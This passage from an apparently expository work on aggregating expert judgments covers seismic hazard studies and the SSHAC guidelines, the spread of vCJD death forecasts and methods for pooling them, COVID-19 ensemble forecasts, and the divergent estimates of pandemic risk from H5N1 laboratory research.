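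Means are more sensitive to extreme estimates. In a comment printed in a 1992 seismic standard (U.S. Department of Energy, 1992), a reviewer said that including expert 5 increased a mean-based design acceleration by 25–40%. On a curve as steep as EPRI's at Paducah, where a 90% increase in acceleration cuts the probability to a fifth, this is equivalent to roughly doubling the yearly probability of a given level of shaking. The department still included expert 5. It expected the dispute to last another 18 months to two years and reasoned that an estimate that was too high would keep engineering assessments more stable in the meantime. If major upgrades then appeared necessary, engineers were to repeat the assessment without expert 5. The reviewer replied that engineers already add a margin at each step, and that these margins can multiply the final requirement by two or three.

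Some analysts avoided the problem by using medians. In a study for the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Jean Savy of Livermore recommended the median curves for design. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something similar for new plants. According to its *Issue 199*, it based their design earthquakes on a median yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, derived from 29 existing sites. Using a median keeps one extreme expert from distorting a design standard, but the expected number of accidents across many plants still depends on the mean.

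### How Livermore closed the gap

Livermore's first investigation, in 1987, found three technical differences between the studies. They had counted earthquakes above different minimum magnitudes and used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil and rock conditions. The investigation did not explain why competent specialists had chosen such different inputs.

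In the early 1990s, Livermore's researchers traced the gap to the way they had questioned their experts. The National Research Council reports that correcting for this reduced the difference between the mean curves from orders of magnitude to small factors, which was satisfactory agreement given the other uncertainties. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* contains Livermore's new estimates.

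In the 1980s, the ground-motion experts weighted whole models and had little contact with each other or with Livermore's staff, who did not want to influence them. In the new interviews in the 1990s, Livermore asked the experts to estimate the shaking itself, with its uncertainty, for particular magnitudes and distances. An expert who has to state the acceleration 10 kilometres from a magnitude 6 earthquake is more likely to notice when a favourite formula gives an implausible answer.

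The way analysts ask about earthquake rates can also inflate the uncertainty by accident. Seismologists usually describe a region with the formula log₁₀N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. Suppose the historical record shows one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years, and an expert thinks that b is either 0.8 or 1.0. To match the record, a must be 2.2 if b is 0.8, and 3.0 if b is 1.0. The first pair implies an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more every 400 years, and the second implies one every 1,000 years. But if the analyst asks about a and b separately and treats them as independent, the calculation also pairs an a of 3.0 with a b of 0.8, which implies one every 63 years, and an a of 2.2 with a b of 1.0, which implies one every 6,300 years. The range grows from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 100, and the mean rate nearly triples, although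 the expert never believed either new pair. Showing experts the rates that their answers imply would reveal the mistake.

Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) write in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that no "completely satisfactory explanation" of the original differences emerged, though they agree that procedure mattered more than earth science. The gap shrank when Livermore changed how it questioned its experts, which is good evidence that the questioning caused much of the gap but weaker evidence that the lower estimates were right. In a later assessment of the risk to existing plants, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran its calculations separately with EPRI's 1989 curves, Livermore's 1994 curves and new curves based on Geological Survey work from 2008.

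### The 1997 guidelines

Budnitz and his six co-authors were the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up in 1993. Some sponsors first wanted the committee to decide between the two studies, but it chose to write guidelines that would lead different groups to comparable results.

The committee defined four levels of study, which suit increasingly important and controversial questions:

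| Level | How the study uses experts |
|---|---|
| 1 | An analyst, the "technical integrator", reviews the literature and weights the competing models |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts the researchers who proposed the models |
| 3 | The integrator also brings these researchers together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of experts weights the models, and a "technical facilitator/integrator" runs the debates and combines the panel's judgments |

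A project can use different levels for different questions. In the committee's example, engineers need to estimate the earthquake hazard at a large bridge in Illinois, and one geologist argues that deposits in the nearby Wabash Valley show that a large earthquake occurs every 250 to 500 years. The integrator could hold a Level 3 workshop on this claim alone and settle everything else from the literature.

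The committee also separated the roles an expert can play. A proponent argues for one model, while an evaluator judges how credible every model is, including rivals to their own. Someone may play both roles at different times, but the numbers in the final calculation come from evaluators.

This change can remove much of a disagreement. Suppose one model puts a yearly probability at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. One expert prefers the first model by 55% to 45%, and another prefers the second by the same margin. If each must choose one model, their answers differ by a factor of 100, but if each weights both models, their mean probabilities differ by only about 22%. The committee saw something similar when it tested its ideas on ground-motion experts, who disagreed about which single model they would use but gave remarkably similar weights to the whole set.

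### Weights on a logic tree

A logic tree turns these judgments into a calculation. Each fork is an uncertain assumption, and each branch is one possible answer. The evaluators give the branches at each fork weights that add up to one. A path from the trunk to a tip is a complete set of assumptions and produces one hazard curve, whose weight is the product of the weights along the path.

Suppose evaluators give a 40% probability that a nearby fault is active, and weights of 70% and 30% to ground-motion models A and B. The tree has four paths:

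| Fault | Ground-motion model | Weight of the path | Yearly probability of damaging shaking | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | A | 42% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| Inactive | B | 18% | 1 in 100,000 | 11% |
| Active | A | 28% | 1 in 100,000 | 16% |
| Active | B | 12% | 1 in 10,000 | 71% |

The mean is about 1 in 59,000. It is still an arithmetic average, so the highest estimate dominates it, but the analyst can now see which assumptions are responsible. If geologists dig a trench and find that the fault is inactive, the analyst deletes the lower half of the table and rescales the other weights, which reduces the mean to about 1 in 270,000. With only an average of four experts' final answers, the analyst could not tell what to investigate or how to revise the result.

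A ground-motion model may work well for distant earthquakes and badly for close ones, so the committee discouraged analysts from giving models the same weights at all magnitudes and distances without a scientific reason.

### Representing a community

The committee wanted the weights to represent the "center, the body, and the range" of views that the informed technical community would hold if it did the study itself. At Level 4, evaluators therefore first give their own estimates and uncertainty, then estimate what the whole community would conclude if everyone had seen the same data and joined the same debates.

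The second stage gave the committee a way to deal with outliers. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that a large region of the United States could have earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Mercalli scale, which means total destruction. An equal-weight average across a panel of five would give this opinion a weight of one fifth. The committee argued that the weight should be one hundredth if the expert agrees that no one else among a hundred specialists would take the possibility seriously. In the earlier example of four experts at 1 in 100,000 and one at 1 in 1,000, that change would reduce the mean about tenfold, to 1 in 50,000.

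The committee meant this rule only for views that are both far from the others and poorly supported by data or reasoning. It preferred equal weights where possible, if the experts were equally credible and had seen the same evidence. But high outliers get more scrutiny than low ones, because the committee advised facilitators not to spend time on an expert whose estimate is unusually low, since removing it barely changes the mean. This could bias the hazard estimate downwards if unusual opinions in both directions are equally likely to be right. A lone expert who is correct would also have little influence on a result that aims to represent the community.

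### The National Research Council's criticisms

A National Research Council panel reviewed the committee's drafts and final report. The panel liked the distinction between proponents and evaluators and thought skilled facilitation could improve hazard studies, but it was "not sure that experts can truly assess the view of the whole informed community". An evaluator who has to guess what a hundred colleagues would conclude after a hypothetical debate may just repeat their own opinion.

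The panel also found some of the statistics more elaborate than the data justified. The committee had insisted on separating uncertainty due to randomness in future earthquakes from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which research could reduce. The panel thought this distinction was sometimes ambiguous and doubted that it helped the people who use the results. It also thought informal judgment might combine experts' opinions at least as well as the committee's formulas. It expected the full procedure to be so expensive that only critical facilities would use it.

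The National Research Council's *Letter Report of the Panel on Seismic Hazard Evaluation, March 1995* (1995) warned that the facilitator could become a "super expert" who overrules everyone else. Two strong facilitators might then reach different answers from the same experts, although the committee's test of success was that separate groups should get comparable results. The final guidelines state explicitly that the facilitator is not a super-expert, but still allow the facilitator to depart from equal weights.

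Comparable results are not necessarily accurate, and earthquakes are too rare to provide a test of accuracy. If shaking of a given strength has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 at each of 69 sites, the expected number of such events across all the sites is about 0.2 in 30 years. If the true probability is ten times lower, the expected number is 0.02, and in both cases the most likely outcome is no such event at any site.

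### Performance weighting

Performance weighting, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s and 1990s, weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For instance, a ground-motion expert might estimate the acceleration that an instrument recorded at a certain distance from a past earthquake.

For each question, experts usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one by chance. It comes from a standard statistical test based on

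2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

where N is the number of questions and s₁ to s₄ are the fractions of true answers in each interval. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert with 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, scores about 0.00014.

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the background is normally log-uniform. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The combined distribution is a linear pool with these weights. Information scores seldom differ by more than a small factor, while the calibration scores in this example differ by a factor of more than 4,000.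 An expert therefore cannot gain much weight by giving narrow ranges that turn out wrong.

Because the analyst normally chooses the cut-off that makes the pool perform best on the test questions, good results on those questions prove little. Researchers have therefore calculated the weights from some of the questions and tested them on the others. Robert Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one question at a time and found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased against the method because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did worst on it, and the pool is then used to predict the answer to that question.

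Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The advantage came from narrower distributions, which were about twice as informative. Performance weighting was somewhat less well calibrated than equal weighting, which is a real drawback for a nuclear regulator, who cares most about not understating a rare danger.

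These checks show that skill on some test questions carries over to other test questions, but not that it carries over to the questions a study is about, which have no known answers. In the eastern United States, instruments have recorded many small earthquakes but almost no large ones nearby. An expert may give excellent ranges for the small ones and still use the wrong theory to extrapolate to magnitude 7. Performance weighting can also give almost all the weight to one or two experts, which nearly eliminates from the result any theory that only the others hold. Weights on a logic tree would keep that theory in the calculation, but they depend on the evaluators' judgment, which is not tested under the guidelines. An analyst could combine the two methods by using test questions to decide how much to trust each evaluator's weights.

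### How the guidelines are used now

Level 3, in which a small team listens to debates and then sets the weights itself, has become the main form of large study. A Level 3 project that ran from April 2008 to December 2011 produced a new model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, according to PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities*. The project used historical and geological data on earthquakes from 1568 to 2008. After the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi disaster in Japan, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the operators of every active American nuclear plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard, and they relied on Level 3 studies to do so.

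The current edition is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018. It is not legally binding, but it describes a method that the regulator accepts. It no longer asks teams to represent what the community would think, which the National Research Council had doubted experts could judge. Teams instead try to capture the range of "technically defensible interpretations", so an interpretation needs good evidence and reasoning rather than many supporters. Specialists have also used the procedure in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, and some have begun to apply it to other natural hazards.

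The regulator has since extended it to the effect of local soil and rock, one of the three differences that Livermore identified in 1987. In *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2*, Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues (2021) built logic trees for the ground beneath two test sites, in South Carolina and California. At both sites, uncertainty about some properties of the ground was at least as large as uncertainty about the earthquakes or the ground-motion models. Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission have used lessons from that study in updated hazard reports for individual plants. The Commission's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* lists reports issued between May 2023 and September 2025.

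## Epidemic forecasts checked against what happened

Epidemic forecasts can eventually be compared with a death toll, whereas earthquakes are too rare to show which hazard estimate was right. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, epidemiologists forecast how many people in Britain would die of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease caused by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The forecasts ranged from fewer than 100 deaths to more than a million. The UK toll is 178, and the last known patient there died in 2016, according to *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025).

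### The vCJD forecasts

Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002) estimate in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* that about 750,000 infected cattle entered the British food supply, most before they showed symptoms. The government announced a possible link between BSE and vCJD in 1996. Cousens, Vynnycky and colleagues (1997) published an early forecast, *Predicting the CJD epidemic in humans*, in January 1997, when doctors had confirmed 14 cases. Cousens told the press that anything from hundreds to thousands of new cases would fit the data, the journalist Leff reported. One intermediate scenario produced about 1,600 cases.

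Azra Ghani and her colleagues used deaths from variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) up to the end of 1997 and found that the eventual total could be anywhere from a very small number to over a million. In August 2000, with two more years of data, they narrowed the range to between 63 and 136,000. *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (HUM-MOLGEN, 2000) reports that they had tried more than five million combinations of assumptions. *Scientists scale back predictions of CJD epidemic* (Connor, 2000) reports that Britain already had 79 reported cases by then, so the lower limit was out of date.

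Two other teams published lower figures. Valleron, Boelle and colleagues (2001), in *Estimation of epidemic size and incubation time based on age characteristics*, forecast 205 cases in total, with an upper 95% limit of 403. d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2001), in *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic*, thought several thousand cases were possible. According to innovations-report's *BSE's epidemic proportions*, Cousens said he was surprised that Valleron's team could be so certain that there would be fewer than about 400 cases.

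The Imperial group's range was still much wider. Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection*, also considered whether sheep had caught BSE. According to innovations-report's *BSE in sheep*, they forecast 50 to 50,000 future deaths from infected cattle alone, and 110 to 150,000 in the worst case for sheep.

The upper limit then fell quickly. In *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (2003), Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues report an upper limit of about 50,000 future cases using data to the end of 2000, 7,000 with another year of data, and 540 with a year more. Their best estimate with the latest data was 40 future deaths. They attribute the change entirely to two years of falling deaths and the stable ages of the victims.

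### Which assumptions made the range so wide

Most of the forecasts used back-calculation, a method that epidemiologists had developed for AIDS. It relates three quantities:

cases in year u = sum over earlier years t of (infections in year t × fraction of incubation periods that last u − t years)

Someone who knows any two of the number of infections, the incubation period and the number of cases each year can calculate the third. For BSE, scientists had the yearly cases and a rough incubation period from experiments on cattle, so they could estimate infections and make good short-term forecasts. Ghani's group predicted that BSE in Portugal would peak in 1999, and it did. For vCJD, scientists knew only the number of deaths, so they could not estimate infections in the same way.

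By the end of 1999, 56 people had died of vCJD. Suppose everyone who caught the disease did so in 1988. If half of all incubation periods are shorter than 11 years, about 112 people caught it. If only one in a thousand is that short, 56,000 did. The early deaths fit both possibilities. Ghani and colleagues plotted about 15,000 scenarios that fitted the data to the end of 1999. The small epidemics mostly had short incubation periods with little variation, and the large ones had long and variable incubation periods.

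When a disease has a long incubation period, many infected people die of something else before it can kill them. This is why d'Aignaux and his colleagues found that the data fitted anywhere from a few hundred to several million infections, but several thousand deaths at most. An average of the teams' infection estimates would therefore have been a poor guide to deaths.

A second unknown was how many people one infected cow could infect. Thousands might eat meat from the same animal, but BSE might rarely pass from cattle to humans. The Oxford group's worst case fell from more than 100 human cases per infected cow in 1999 to about two by 2000.

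The median age at death was only 28 or 29, and Ghani's group considered three explanations: young people were more susceptible, ate riskier food, or became ill sooner after infection. If young people simply became ill sooner, older victims should have appeared as the epidemic went on. The ages stayed the same, which suggested that fewer people were at high risk and ruled out some of the largest epidemics. Valleron's team made the stronger assumption that risk fell exponentially after the age of 15, and also assumed that all infections happened between 1980 and 1989. Together these assumptions linked the victims' ages to the incubation period, which the team estimated at 16.7 years on average, and gave a much narrower forecast.

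Ghani's group forecast deaths only among people with the MM version of the prion protein gene, about 40% of the British population. Every early patient whom doctors tested had this version, so the group had no cases from which to estimate the risk to anyone else.

### What averages of the ranges would have predicted

The table shows the arithmetic and geometric means of the two ends of each range. The forecasts published in 2002 and 2003 are for future deaths, so the last column counts only deaths after their data ended (94 after 2000 and 57 after 2002).

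| Forecast | Range | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford group (2000), total | 63 to 136,000 | 2,900 | 68,000 | 178 |
| Ferguson and colleagues (2002), cattle only | 50 to 50,000 | 1,600 | 25,000 | 94 |
| Ferguson and colleagues (2002), worst case for sheep | 110 to 150,000 | 4,100 | 75,000 | 94 |
| Ghani and colleagues (2003), deaths data only | 9 to 540 | 70 | 270 | 57 |
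| Ghani and colleagues (2003), with appendix survey | 10 to 2,600 | 160 | 1,300 | 57 |

The geometric mean was closer every time, but for the forecast made in 2000 it was 16 times too high, while the arithmetic mean was about 380 times too high. Both means were too high because the early ranges were lopsided. Their lower ends could not be far below the number of people already dead, but their upper ends depended on assumptions that nobody could yet test. The Oxford range also gave no probabilities for the totals that fitted the data, so there was no particular reason to treat its midpoint as the most likely total.

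Combining the teams' forecasts would have helped only partly. Adding the 84 deaths up to the end of 2000 to the geometric mean of Ferguson's cattle-only range gives about 1,700 deaths. The geometric mean of that figure and Valleron's 205 is about 580, more than three times the actual number of deaths. Valleron's forecast alone was only 15% too high, but nobody could have known in 2001 to give it most of the weight. Its estimate of the incubation period was less accurate. Roberts and colleagues' fit to the whole epidemic gives an average of about 12 years, just below Valleron's 95% range of 12.4 to 23.2 years.

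Weighting the assumptions by probability would have been more informative. In 2000 the Oxford group forecast fewer than 6,000 cases if the average incubation period was at most 60 years, and up to 136,000 if it was longer. Giving the longer period a 1% probability would put the expected number of cases at no more than about 7,300, and giving it 10% would raise that limit to 19,000. Related diseases provided some evidence about the incubation period. Ghani and colleagues cite averages of 10 to 13 years for kuru, a human prion disease, and 9 to 10 years for CJD caught through medical treatment. However, these diseases pass from human to human, and infections that cross from another species may take longer to develop.

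What forecasters could learn from a survey of tissue samples also depended on an untested assumption about how early the test could detect infection. The survey found no sign of infection in 3,170 samples, mostly from appendixes. If the test worked during the last 75% of the incubation period, this result cut the upper limit from about 140,000 cases to 80,000. If it worked only during the last 50%, the result added no information. Later surveys found abnormal prion protein in about 1 in 2,000 to 4,000 appendixes, far more than the number of patients would suggest. Roberts and colleagues warn that some of these appendixes came from before the known BSE epidemic or from people born after food controls became strict. The death toll from vCJD is known, but the number of people infected is therefore still uncertain.

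### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging gives each model a starting probability, then changes these weights according to how well each model predicted the data. For a future outcome y, data D and models M₁, M₂ and so on, the forecast is a linear pool:

P(y | D) = P(M₁ | D) × P(y | M₁, D) + P(M₂ | D) × P(y | M₂, D) + …

The vertical bar means "given". The weight of each model comes from Bayes' theorem:

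P(Mᵢ | D) = P(D | Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ) ÷ [P(D | M₁) × P(M₁) + P(D | M₂) × P(M₂) + …]

P(Mᵢ) is the model's starting weight, and P(D | Mᵢ) is the probability of the data under that model. If the model has adjustable parameters, such as the average incubation period, this probability is an average over their possible values, weighted by how plausible each value seemed beforehand. A model flexible enough to fit almost any data therefore gains less weight from fitting the actual data.

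This method could not have shown in 2000 which vCJD forecast was right. Suppose one model predicts 200 total deaths and another predicts 100,000. For 1995 to 1999, the small-epidemic model predicts 4, 8, 12, 15 and 17 deaths, and the large-epidemic model predicts 4, 7, 11, 15 and 19. The actual numbers were 3, 10, 10, 18 and 15. If yearly deaths vary randomly around a predicted average λ, the Poisson formula gives the probability of x deaths as e^(−λ) × λ^x ÷ x!. Multiplying these probabilities over the five years shows that the data were only 1.7 times as likely under the small-epidemic model as under the large-epidemic model. The next table continues the example with the actual deaths for each year.

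| Year | Actual deaths | Small-epidemic model | Large-epidemic model | Average forecast of the total, equal starting weights | Average forecast of the total, 1% starting weight on the large epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 37,000 | 790 |
| 2000 | 28 | 19 | 25 | 76,000 | 3,300 |
| 2001 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 19,000 | 440 |
| 2002 | 17 | 19 | 41 | 203 | 200 |

At the end of 1999, the two choices of starting weights give forecasts that differ by a factor of nearly 50. The high death toll in 2000 makes both forecasts worse. But by the end of 2002, the data are about 32,000 times as likely under the small-epidemic model, so the starting weights hardly matter.

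Roberts and colleagues face the same difficulty with the 60% of people who do not have the MM gene. Doctors have confirmed only one vCJD case among them, in a patient who died in 2016. The team tried many combinations of infection risk and incubation period and weighted each by its likelihood, the probability it gave to that single case:

likelihood = μ₂₀₁₆ × e^(−μₚₐₛₜ)

Here μ₂₀₁₆ is the number of cases the combination predicts for 2016, and μₚₐₛₜ is the number it predicts for all years so far. This is in effect Bayesian model averaging with equal starting weights. It gives an average of 2.7 future cases and a 48% chance of none.

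One case is little evidence, so the forecast still depends heavily on the assumptions. The team normally used a lognormal distribution for the incubation period. Replacing it with a Cauchy distribution, which makes extremely long incubation periods more likely, raises the average to 6.6 cases. If doctors also missed four past cases, the average rises to 17.9. Deliberately pessimistic assumptions give about 65.

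Earlier forecasts for these other genotypes were much higher, but the second wave they projected has not appeared. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, forecast a peak of about 11 cases a year (95% range 1 to 65), some of them from blood transfusions. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2010 forecast of 390 future cases (95% range 84 to 3,000).

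### Stacking and weights based on past success

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is true, so with enough data it usually gives almost all the weight to one of them. Stacking instead looks for the mixture that predicts best, even if every model is wrong. The analyst fits the models to some of the data, has them predict the rest, and chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that maximize the sum over all the predicted outcomes yᵢ of

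ln[w₁p₁(yᵢ) + w₂p₂(yᵢ) + …]

where p₁(yᵢ) is the probability that model 1 gave to the outcome. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.

Suppose model A is better when an epidemic grows and model B is better when it shrinks. In 52 of 100 weeks, A gave the actual outcome a probability of 40% and B gave it 10%. In the other 48 weeks, the figures were reversed. With equal starting weights, Bayesian model averaging gives A a weight of 99.6%, because A did better in four more weeks than B did, and each extra week multiplies the odds in A's favor by four. Stacking gives A a weight of only 53%. The stacked forecast gives the outcome a probability of about 25% every week, while Bayesian model averaging, which relies almost entirely on A, gives it about 40% in some weeks and 10% in others.

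Stacking would not have fixed the early vCJD forecasts either. It needs outcomes that the models predicted differently, and in 2000 there were only five yearly death tolls, which fitted small and large epidemics about equally well. A model's success at predicting next year's deaths might also be weak evidence that it would predict the final total well.

COVID-19 provided far more outcomes to check forecasts against. *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)* (2021) lists stacking among the methods tried on COVID-19 projections. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began publishing a combined forecast with weights based on past performance alongside its ordinary one in February 2021. But Ray (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and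 deaths*, found that an equally weighted median was a good choice and performance weights could help when some forecasters had a stable record of success. In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026), weights that changed with recent performance improved the forecasts from a set of ten models, but the study did not compare them with the Hub's forecasts.

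### The pooling rules tested on COVID-19

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead under stated assumptions, such as high or low vaccination. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed 14 rounds of projections from February 2021 to November 2022, each with four to nine models. It compared an ordinary linear pool with two alternatives. The first, a trimmed linear pool, drops the highest and lowest of the models' cumulative probabilities at each value and averages the rest. The second, a version of quantile averaging, takes the median of the models' values at each quantile instead of the mean.

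Even a good model's projection can be wrong if its assumptions turn out to be false. The researchers therefore scored only the scenarios closest to what happened, and stopped scoring a round once an unexpected variant became dominant. This left 31% of the scenario-weeks to score.

They used two measures. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's range, which should be 95% for a 95% range. The weighted interval score, for which lower is better, combines the error of the median with a score for each of several ranges. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, that score is

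(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

A 95% range of 1,000 to 2,000 deaths scores 1,000 if the outcome is inside it, and lower scores are better. If 2,100 people die, it scores 1,000 + 40 × 100 = 5,000. A range of 500 to 2,500 would have scored 2,000, so an unsure forecaster does better by giving a wide range.

The trimmed linear pool scored better than both the ordinary pool and the median of quantiles. It was also much more reliable than individual models:

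| Quantity | Coverage of the 95% range, trimmed linear pool | Coverage, median of individual models |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

Across 42 combinations of round and quantity, the trimmed pool had the best score 19 times and was among the top three 39 times. Its scores were 39% to 58% better than those of a simple model that assumed current levels would continue, but worse than those of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which could use more recent data for most weeks. The pool also did badly during the Delta wave, when vaccine protection faded faster than most of the teams had expected, an error that pooling could not correct.

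Linear pooling did well partly because the individual models were overconfident. When every model is well calibrated but their forecasts differ, a linear pool is too wide. Here the models' ranges were too narrow, so the extra width from their disagreement helped.

How well a pooling method works also depends on why the forecasts disagree. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) simulated an outbreak among 1,000 people with four models that assumed different transmission rates. Two of the models assumed permanent immunity and two assumed that immunity fades. If immunity fades, the disease can either die out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 infections in a year, or persist, with 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept both possibilities, while quantile averaging put its second peak between them, at 1,000 to 1,500. The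 linear pool scored better for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

Fading immunity had little effect on the highest number of cases in any week, because the first wave was usually the largest. For this peak, the models differed mainly in their transmission rates, and quantile averaging scored better for 54% of outcomes. That share rose to 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates, so that their differences resembled random errors around the truth. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over 50 years of research, favors quantile averaging overall. It cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both linear and logarithmic pooling when individual forecasts had large biases.

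The vCJD teams disagreed in a way more like the dispute over immunity, because they made different assumptions about the incubation period and who was susceptible. Quantile averaging on the logarithmic scale, with equal weights on Valleron's forecast and one centred on 1,700 deaths, would have given a forecast centred near 580. A linear pool with the same weights would have kept half its probability on Valleron's forecast, which was close to the eventual toll.

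## The chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic

In 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his group in the Netherlands had altered H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people, so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such research hoped it would help the world prepare for pandemics, while critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start one. The US government paused funding for the research in October 2014. Within about three months, scientists had published estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of two billion. Unlike the vCJD forecasts, these estimates can't be checked against a final count.

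### The two estimates

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world. They estimated the chance of infection from the records of US government laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Workers there had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours, or about one per 100 full-time years of work. The chance of global spread in published models ranged from 5% to 60%. The resulting risk of a pandemic is 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

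In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that this calculation ignored the precautions at his laboratory. He put the yearly chance of infection at 1 in 10 million per person, and the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on at 2.5 × 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-5. The product is 2.5 × 10^-13 to 3 × 10^-12 per person per year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expected someone there to catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years.

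The low ends of the two ranges differ by a factor of two billion, and so do the high ends. Comparing the low end of one range with the high end of the other gives a factor of 170 million or 24 billion, depending on the pairing, so the estimates differ by about eight to ten orders of magnitude.

### Measured and assumed reductions

The chance of infection accounts for a factor of 100,000 in the gap, and the chance of spread for a factor of 20,000. Both break down into smaller steps:

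| Step | Reduction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Infection: different accident records | 175 | Measured, but per person with access instead of per full-time worker |
| Infection: counting only viruses | 4 | No recorded cases, which Fouchier treated as fewer than one |
| Infection: extra containment and training | 10 | Assumed |
| Infection: vaccination | 3 | Measured for flu vaccines in healthy adults |
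| Infection: antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Measured for other flu infections |
| Spread: vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumed, with reference to earlier studies |
| Spread: quarantine | 100 | Assumed, from the 100 or so people an adult normally meets in five days |
| Spread: the virus is less transmissible in humans | 2 | Assumed, from results in ferrets |

Together, the four assumed reductions lower Fouchier's estimate by a factor of 200,000. Without them, his method would give a yearly risk of 5 × 10^-8 to 6 × 10^-7 per person, which is still 10,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

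Much of that remaining gap comes from the largest step in the table, the choice of accident records. Fouchier used accidents reported to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) over 70,000 person-years from 2004 to 2010. Those person-years include everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however little time they spent there. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred records of hours worked. If people with access spent an average of a tenth of their working time in the laboratory, the accident rate per full-time worker would be ten times the rate per person.

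The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Lipsitch and Inglesby made a second estimate from the CDC reports, based on four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, that put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. That is about 40 million times Fouchier's figure for his whole laboratory, instead of two billion times. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, complained that inconsistent units made the published estimates nearly impossible to compare.

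### What zero recorded infections can show

None of the infections in the CDC reports involved a virus. Fouchier therefore took the yearly risk of a viral infection to be less than 1 in 70,000 per person, or less than 1 in 2,044 per laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that zero events in n years gives a 95% upper limit of 3/n, not 1/n. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of seeing no events in n years is about e^(−np), which is 5% when p is 3/n.

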